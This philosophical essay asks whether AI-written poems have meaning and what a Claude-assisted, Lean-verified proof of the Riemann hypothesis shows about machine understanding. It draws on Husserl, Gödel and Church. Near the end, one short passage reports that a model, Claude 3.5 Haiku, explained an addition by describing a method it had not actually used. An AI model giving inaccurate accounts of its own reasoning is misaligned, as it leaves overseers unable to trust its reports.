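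Intentionalism is the view that a text means what its author meant by it. Knapp and Michaels hold an extreme version, in which marks that nobody intended have no meaning. They mention computers too, and argue that whether computers can speak depends on whether they can have intentions, which the beach example does not help to decide. (Philosophers disagree about whether language models have such intentions.)

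William Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley had argued the opposite in "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946). They said a poem belongs to the public once it exists, because it is made of a language everyone shares. They were leading figures in New Criticism, a movement that studied poems apart from their authors' lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roman Ingarden*, Ingarden's book on literature was crucial to the movement's development. In the 1960s the French critic Roland Barthes went further and declared the author dead, describing a text as "a tissue of citations" that comes together in the reader. Marklová, Vinš and colleagues write in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) that a language model is almost a textbook case of Barthes's author.

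Misprints support the public view. If a printer turns "righteous indignation" into "righteous indigestion", readers laugh because the new phrase means something, though nobody intended it. But the public meanings of words change over time. In 1744 the English poet Mark Akenside wrote of a creator's "plastic arm", meaning an arm that shapes things. Someone who reads the phrase in today's English will imagine an artificial limb. So even a critic who ignores Akenside's intentions needs something to connect his marks with the English of 1744 rather than ours.

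The marks on the beach have no connection to any language, because the wave would have left the same shapes if English had never existed. A language model gets the word "slumber" from people, just as it does the name "Peano", so the beach example is a poor guide to machine-written poems. If the words in such a poem keep their ordinary meanings, grammar combines those meanings even in sentences that nobody has written before.

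Ingarden would not have accepted the last step so easily, because he thought that sentences, like word meanings, originate in conscious acts. On his account, a machine-written poem might consist of meaningful words that become sentences only when someone reads them. However, an English speaker can work out what a new sentence literally means from its words and their order, without knowing whether anyone composed it.

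Two poems used by Marklová and her colleagues show what readers want from a poem besides its literal meaning. In "The Jellyfish Museum", by the Czech-Ukrainian poet Marie Iljašenko, old acquaintances meet among tanks of glowing jellyfish. The dead jellyfish may allude to a war memorial outside the museum, which would make this partly an anti-war poem. When the researchers gave the opening to the language model GPT-4.5 and asked for another stanza, the result rhymed, unlike the original, and resembled clichéd love poetry. Readers who think Iljašenko's jellyfish allude to the memorial rely on beliefs about what she knew and was doing.

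The other poem, by T. R. Field, consists almost entirely of invented words. It sounds like a prayer to Lomikel, a god who lives in the sewers and appears throughout Field's work. No public dictionary contains these words, so a reader has to learn what they suggest from Field's other poems. GPT-4.5's continuation had no trace of a prayer and included some real Slovak words.

Intentionalists therefore have a good case about allusions, irony and private vocabulary, but a poor one about literal meaning. The words of a machine-written poem can mean that the jellyfish are dead. Whether the poem can allude to a war memorial depends on whether something in the machine, or someone using it, had the same role as Iljašenko's knowledge. Sometimes a person has that role. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) describes a model called Naomi Efron that human experts trained with their feedback. An intentionalist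 could credit those experts with some of what its poems mean.

McGrath (2023), in *AI and the Human Difference*, sets a higher standard, arguing that only a machine able to intend meaning would have general intelligence. He sees ancient art as an example of the human habit of turning signs into something meaningful. Ancient art also shows that intention alone is not enough for readers to understand a sign, since we can be confident that a cave painter meant something by a row of dots and still have no idea what.

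### Czech readers and machine-written stanzas

Marklová and her colleagues tested whether readers could tell human poetry from AI poetry. They took 16 Czech poems, half contemporary poems and half nonsense verse, cut each at a natural break, and asked GPT-4.5 to continue it. They did not edit its stanzas or choose among several attempts. Each opening then had a pair of continuations, one human stanza and one AI stanza. Each of 126 native speakers read one stanza from each pair, guessed whether a person or an AI had written it, and then rated it on several five-point scales.

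They guessed correctly 45.8 percent of the time, slightly below chance. Neither confidence nor experience with poetry made a difference to their accuracy, though only nine of the readers had an advanced or professional background in literature. The average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, were as follows:

| Stanzas | Liked it | Made sense |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the AI | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Written by a person | 1.4 | 1.7 |
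| Readers thought an AI wrote it | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Readers thought a person wrote it | 2.3 | 2.4 |

Readers correctly identified the contemporary stanzas as human or machine-written only 40.2 percent of the time, which is too far below half to be chance. They must have noticed some difference between the two kinds and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, so Marklová and her colleagues are not quite right to call the stanzas largely indistinguishable. The machine's contemporary stanzas rhymed more and seemed to make more sense, and readers may have taken this as a sign of a human author.

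The ratings do not show whether readers disliked a stanza because they thought a machine had written it, or thought a machine had written it because they disliked it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) examines this by reanalysing an earlier experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery. According to the paper's full title, when people love AI-generated art, "they think a human made it". In the experiment, 230 people who knew nothing about the authors rated ten English poems, guessing who had written each one only after rating it. A stated guess therefore could not have influenced the rating. But the consent page had told people that the study was about authorship, so they may have been guessing silently from the first line.

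Long schooling may not help much either. In *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), four people with more than ten years of education in classical Chinese poetry each judged whether 600 poems were written by humans or machines. They averaged 39 percent on a score that gives equal weight to human and machine poems. Some programs that use word probabilities scored higher, so the machine's poems differed from the human ones in ways these readers missed.

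None of these results shows whether the machine meant anything. Knapp and Michaels built their example on the fact that the walker on the beach could not have distinguished the wave's stanza from Wordsworth's by reading it. The Czech study gives more support to a defender of public language, since readers found the machine's stanzas at least as easy to make sense of as the human ones. But the ratings are a doubtful measure of how much a poem means. Readers gave the human contemporary stanzas 1.6 for making sense and the human nonsense stanzas 1.7, yet nobody would conclude that Iljašenko and her contemporaries mean less than a poet who makes up his words. Readers judged each stanza in isolation, and a stanza that depends on earlier lines, as an allusion often does, will then seem to make less sense than a cliché.

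A better test of public meaning would be to have readers separately write down what a whole poem means, and then check how far they agree. If they agreed as much about a machine-written poem as about a human one, that would be good evidence that the machine-written poem has a meaning in their shared language. To find out whether a model had alluded to the war memorial, researchers would have to look inside the model for a state that represented the memorial, much as they could look for one that represented Peano.

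## The machine-found proof of the Riemann hypothesis

People and computers can check whether a proof is valid, which they can't do with a poem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's language model, Claude. By the next day, computers had checked every step, although Alpöge did not yet understand the whole proof.

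The hypothesis is about prime numbers. There are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, and a standard formula overestimates this count by about 3,100. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit, which here is 100,000. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Riemann thought all the points where this function is zero, apart from some easily located "trivial" ones, have real part 1/2, which puts them on one vertical line in the plane of complex numbers.

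### Who found what

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of Alpöge's announcement. Alpöge writes that he was combining two ideas in a simplified setting and then found the right full-scale situation to try them in. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

His example builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 to prove a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov needed to show that certain equations do not have too many solutions, so he built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repetitions, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most ten solutions. The polynomial's derivative is also zero at a repeated zero, but whole numbers have no derivatives, which makes the method hard to adapt to ordinary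 primes.

Claude proposed the remedy that astonished Alpöge. It imitates each repetition with a theta lift, an operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another, and chains √X of these lifts together to handle primes up to X. For primes up to a million, that means a thousand lifts.

The work ran from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge released only computer code, because he did not know some of the theory well and could not yet write a readable paper. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the written version is about 60,000 pages and that Alpöge's original figure of more than 250,000 was a joke.

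So the machine did not work alone. Alpöge's account is our only evidence of who had which idea. His employer sells Claude, which could bias him towards crediting it, but he is also giving up credit that most mathematicians would have liked to keep.

### What a proof checker does

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. Its kernel, a fairly small program, applies a fixed list of rules. Suppose a file already contains proofs that every prime above 2 is odd and that 7 is a prime above 2. One of the rules permits the step to "7 is odd". The kernel compares the forms of the expressions and accepts the step because they fit the rule. If the file asserted without proof that 9 is prime, the kernel would reject it. The kernel needs no information about primes except their definition, which is another expression.

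A checker can therefore confirm that a proof establishes a formula, but not that the formula means what people think it means. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. Writing this in Lean for all "natural numbers" looks right but gives a false formula, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the formula as a well-formed statement, though it would not accept a proof of it. To notice the mistake, a reader has to know which theorem the author meant.

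This was less of a worry for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, already had a formal statement of it, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, but Lean requires the function to have a value.

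The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on 21 November. Experts had vetted the statement, and dozens of people had compiled the 17 million lines without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly Mathlib's. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Using several checkers matters because Lean's kernel has had a bug of the kind that can let a false proof through. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

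Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports another check, run on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend and found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable version of 300,000 lines. Six kernels accepted the shorter version.

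A certificate of this kind covers only one particular proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that in October three researchers showed that a Lean proof OpenAI had released for a famous problem about fluids did not match the written proof that came with it. A theorem can therefore have a valid formal proof while the argument people are reading is a different one that nobody has checked. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written argument.

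### Finding, certifying and understanding

The Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) quotes this and disagrees. He thinks Conrad's attitude comes from a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and he asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. One of his readers adds that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups even though nobody understands its whole proof, which is spread over many papers by many mathematicians.

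The comparison is imperfect because some steps of Alpöge's proof may have had no human author. Each part of the classification had an author who understood that part, so the understanding existed but was spread over many people.

Writing in *After Math* in September about OpenAI's result on fluids, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical notion of proof, as something a mechanical procedure can check, from an intelligible one, as something that gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use. In the past the two usually went together, because nobody could write down an enormous valid argument without first seeing roughly why the theorem was true. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that AI had provided an answer but not yet a solution, since a solution has to be intelligible as well as correct. Their conclusion depends partly on how they define "solution". A correct proof is enough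 for a mathematician who needs to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true in order to use it for something else.

The mathematician Terence Tao prefers to talk about how well people have digested a proof. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he lists three results from the same day, starting with the best digested. The first had a readable paper, the second had a rough paper with a clear strategy, and the Riemann hypothesis came last.

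Another proof from the same month, of a conjecture Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in 2009, went further in this direction. The conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose values always lie between 0 and 1. They conjectured that if such a polynomial has low degree and its value varies much overall, then flipping some single variable must change the value noticeably on average, however many variables there are. It follows that quantum computers cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need.

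PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running an Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run. Lean accepted the proof. Four computer scientists at MIT and Stanford, who had proved a special case of the quantum result in August, then read it and wrote *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). They organise the argument around four main steps and connect each to earlier work. They also give up some numerical precision to make the main ideas clearer, which they could do only because they knew which parts of the argument the theorem needs and which merely sharpen the numbers.

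Aaronson had not yet understood the proof when he announced it. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson 2026) gives two reasons for believing it: it had a Lean certificate, and experts had gone over it and understood it. He understood the conjecture as well as anyone, since he had helped to formulate it, and he had excellent grounds for thinking it true, but he didn't know why it was true.

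Nobody had published anything comparable for the Riemann hypothesis by the end of November. Rubinstein's draft guide to the proof, which he wrote with help from three companies' AI systems, was 265 pages long on 22 November. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen claims, none of which it proves outright.

### Husserl on signs without insight

For most of his life, Husserl worked on the gap between getting a result and seeing why it holds. In the *Philosophy of Arithmetic* (1891), he observes that we can properly take in groups of perhaps a dozen things at most. For larger numbers we depend on signs, and he describes calculation as deriving signs from other signs by fixed rules. A merchant puts a problem about sacks of grain into figures, works on the figures without needing to think about numbers at all, and then turns the result back into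 a thought about sacks. Husserl thought that a mind able to take in every number directly would have no use for arithmetic.

Husserl was more worried about this by the time of *The Crisis of European Sciences* (1936). He compared algebra practised as a mere technique to a game of cards or chess. People move signs about by the rules, without the thinking that originally gave the signs their sense. He considered such techniques legitimate and even necessary, as long as scientists remembered what they were for.

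"The Origin of Geometry", an essay from the same year, makes a similar point about writing. A written theorem outlives its discoverer, but later readers can accept it passively, as we do a familiar phrase. Husserl calls this sedimentation. A reader who wants more has to reactivate the theorem by having the original insight herself. Husserl saw that nobody could do this for all of geometry, step by step from the beginning, and that a science could go on deriving new sentences from old ones after everybody had stopped grasping the meaning of its first principles.

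The Lean kernel fits the middle step of the 1891 account almost perfectly, but people do the translating before and after it. They decide that Mathlib's formula states the Riemann hypothesis, and they conclude from the kernel's acceptance of the proof that the nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line.

Claude fits Husserl's account less well. Lean's rules determine which steps are legal, but they don't lead to a chain of √X theta lifts, and Husserl's merchant never has to come up with anything like that when she works on her figures. A follower of Husserl could answer that the model is just a more complicated calculator, since its output also comes from operating on numbers by fixed rules. That is true of the model's arithmetic, but Husserl allowed that people's judgments have natural causes too, so the fact that a mechanism follows laws does not show that it lacks insight. His account describes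 how people use signs and was not meant to determine which mechanisms could have insight.

Husserl's account fits human readers best. A number theorist who relies on the hypothesis because of the certificate is in much the same position as a schoolchild who relies on the quadratic formula. However, somebody once understood why the quadratic formula works. Husserl assumes that an original insight lies behind the sediment and that a later reader can recover it.

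For most of Alpöge's code this is still true, because most of it builds up theories that mathematicians already had. The final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of the whole, according to Jay (2026) in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. In the new part, though, there may be no earlier insight to recover, unless Claude had one. In that case, the first person to see why the whole argument works would do so after the written signs were complete. Husserl did not consider this possibility, which reverses the order in his history of geometry, where the insight came before the signs.

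### Gödel, Church and the limits of machines

Several philosophers have argued that machines could not do work of this kind, or at least not all of it. The most famous argument starts from Gödel's theorem. Gödel showed that for any set of axioms and rules that is strong enough for arithmetic and that a computer could list, we can write an arithmetical sentence G which means, in effect, that these rules cannot prove G. If the rules are consistent, they cannot prove G, so G is true.

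In "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961), the British philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a machine working by such rules could never prove its own G, whereas a person can see that G is true. He concluded that no person is a machine of this kind. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can imitate.

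The standard objection, which Putnam raised in 1960, is that a person can see only that G is true *if* the rules are consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the person must also know that the rules are consistent, and nobody can see this for a system as complicated as a brain. People are not very good at judging consistency even for short lists of axioms. Frege thought that the basic laws in his 1893 book were laws of logic, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them.

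Lucas answered that anyone who says the mind is a machine must say whether that machine is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including that 2 + 2 = 5. But people and language models sometimes contradict themselves without going on to assert everything. Alan Turing had already said in 1947 that the theorems in this area limit machines expected to be infallible. Claude is fallible, but its wrong proofs do no lasting harm because Lean rejects them.

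The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not refute Lucas. Gödel's theorem is about sentences that cannot be proved from a system's rules, and the hypothesis can be proved from Lean's. A simple program that listed all possible Lean proofs in order of length would eventually have reached this one, though it would have taken far too long to be practical. Gödel's theorem therefore never implied that a computer could not prove the hypothesis. The result counts more strongly against Penrose's broader claim that mathematical understanding in general depends on something computers cannot imitate. If that were true, we would expect computers to fall behind on problems that people had failed to solve in a century and a half.

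The German philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, who wrote *Digitaler Humanismus* (2018) with Nathalie Weidenfeld, also appeals to Alonzo Church's 1936 theorem. It shows that no algorithm can decide, for every formula of elementary logic, whether it has a proof. Nida-Rümelin concludes that mathematicians who find proofs are not just carrying out an algorithm, and that human reason is therefore more than computation.

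Church's theorem rules out a method that always correctly decides whether a formula has a proof. Mathematicians do not have such a method either, or the hypothesis would not have stayed open for 167 years. The theorem does not rule out a program that finds some proofs and fails to find others. The argument also conflates two meanings of "carrying out an algorithm". Every multiplication inside Claude is part of an algorithm, but that algorithm computes likely next pieces of text, not whether formulas have proofs. If Nida-Rümelin's conclusion is that computers cannot find deep new proofs, the results of 2026 refute it. They do not refute the conclusion that people act for reasons and computers do not, but Church's theorem does not support that conclusion.

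Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith use a different kind of mathematics in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) to argue that no computer can have an intelligence like ours. They say that a brain is a complex system, which keeps changing and depends on its surroundings in ways that no equations we could write would capture, and that computers can only run mathematical models.

Landgrebe and Smith may well be right that nobody can model a brain in enough detail. But their conclusion also requires that a machine must model the brain to do what the brain does, and nobody built Claude by modelling Alpöge's brain. They can reply that Lean is a closed world with exact rules, like the game of Go, and that they always expected machines to do well in such worlds. This is a fair reply about theorems, because a program can try any number of proofs and get a definite verdict on each. It doesn't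 help them with ordinary conversation, which has no such rules. Present chatbots are stronger evidence against their chapter "Why machines will not master human language" than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is.

Forecasters also got it wrong, though without a theory. A week before the announcement, according to Mowshowitz, they expected a proof around 2035.

Ross made no such forecast, because he thought that machines only simulate proof, however well they do it. Since his claim doesn't depend on how well machines perform, a follower of Ross can't use a chatbot's arithmetic errors as evidence that machines do not really add.

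### Is explaining a proof the same as understanding it?

Suppose an examiner wants to know whether a student understands a proof. She asks him to explain a step in his own words, say what would go wrong without some assumption, and prove a related theorem by the same method. If he does this well on questions he has not met before, she will not doubt that he understands the proof. In "Understanding Proofs" (2008), the American philosopher Jeremy Avigad argues along these lines that understanding a proof is a matter of having such abilities.

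The original proof of the Riemann hypothesis had comments in only one of its files. Volunteers trying to shorten it first used software to delete code that the final theorem never used, which removed only about 8 percent. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, reports that they had cut the code by about a fifth within a week. Anthropic's version is more than a hundred times smaller because Sernau, his colleagues and Claude rewrote the argument instead of deleting unused code. It is hard to see how they could have done this without some understanding of how the argument works.

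The understanding behind the readable edition need not have been very deep. Dehaye, who once worked on the zeta function, noted on 27 November that more than 2,000 further changes to the edition had reduced what the final theorem depends on by only 1.5 percent. He thinks the effort is stuck and that shortening the proof much further will take a new idea. He also finds the shorter proof inelegant. If understanding consists in abilities, we should expect this, because abilities come in degrees and someone may be able to tidy an argument without being able to find a better one.

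The opposing view is that explaining, shortening and reusing a proof are signs of understanding, as a fever is a sign of infection. We naturally say that the student could answer *because* he understood. Insight also sometimes comes before any performance. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that the solution to a problem about certain functions came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus. He was certain of it at once, went on with his conversation, and checked it later at home. Husserl would say that Poincaré already understood the solution when he boarded, and that his understanding lay in the experience of seeing that it was true.

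The first point is weak. Fragility explains why a glass breaks, but it is still a disposition, which rests on how the glass is made. The second is more difficult for the ability view, though its defenders can say that Poincaré acquired an ability on the step of the omnibus and first used it at home. They can also point to Kempe, who was wrongly sure he saw why four colours are enough for any map. If Poincaré had got home and found he could prove nothing, he would have said he only thought he had understood. So the experience is not enough without the abilities, but this does not settle whether a machine student that has the abilities also needs the experience, which is what the two sides disagree about.

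A language model's explanations can also mislead. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers, its explanation described carrying the 1, but it had used a quite different method. A good explanation may therefore be a copy of explanations in the model's training text. Someone who thinks understanding consists of abilities can accept this and ask for harder tests.

Number theorists have a suitable test of understanding. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn studied a function that has the same sort of symmetry as the zeta function but also has zeros off the critical line. Any correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis must therefore use some fact about the zeta function that is false of theirs, most likely its connection with the primes. A mathematician who understands a proof should be able to say where it uses this fact and what happens if we apply the argument to the other function. The kernel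 cannot do this, since it only accepts or rejects what it is given. A model might be able to, and because the proof is new, the model could not simply repeat a published answer.
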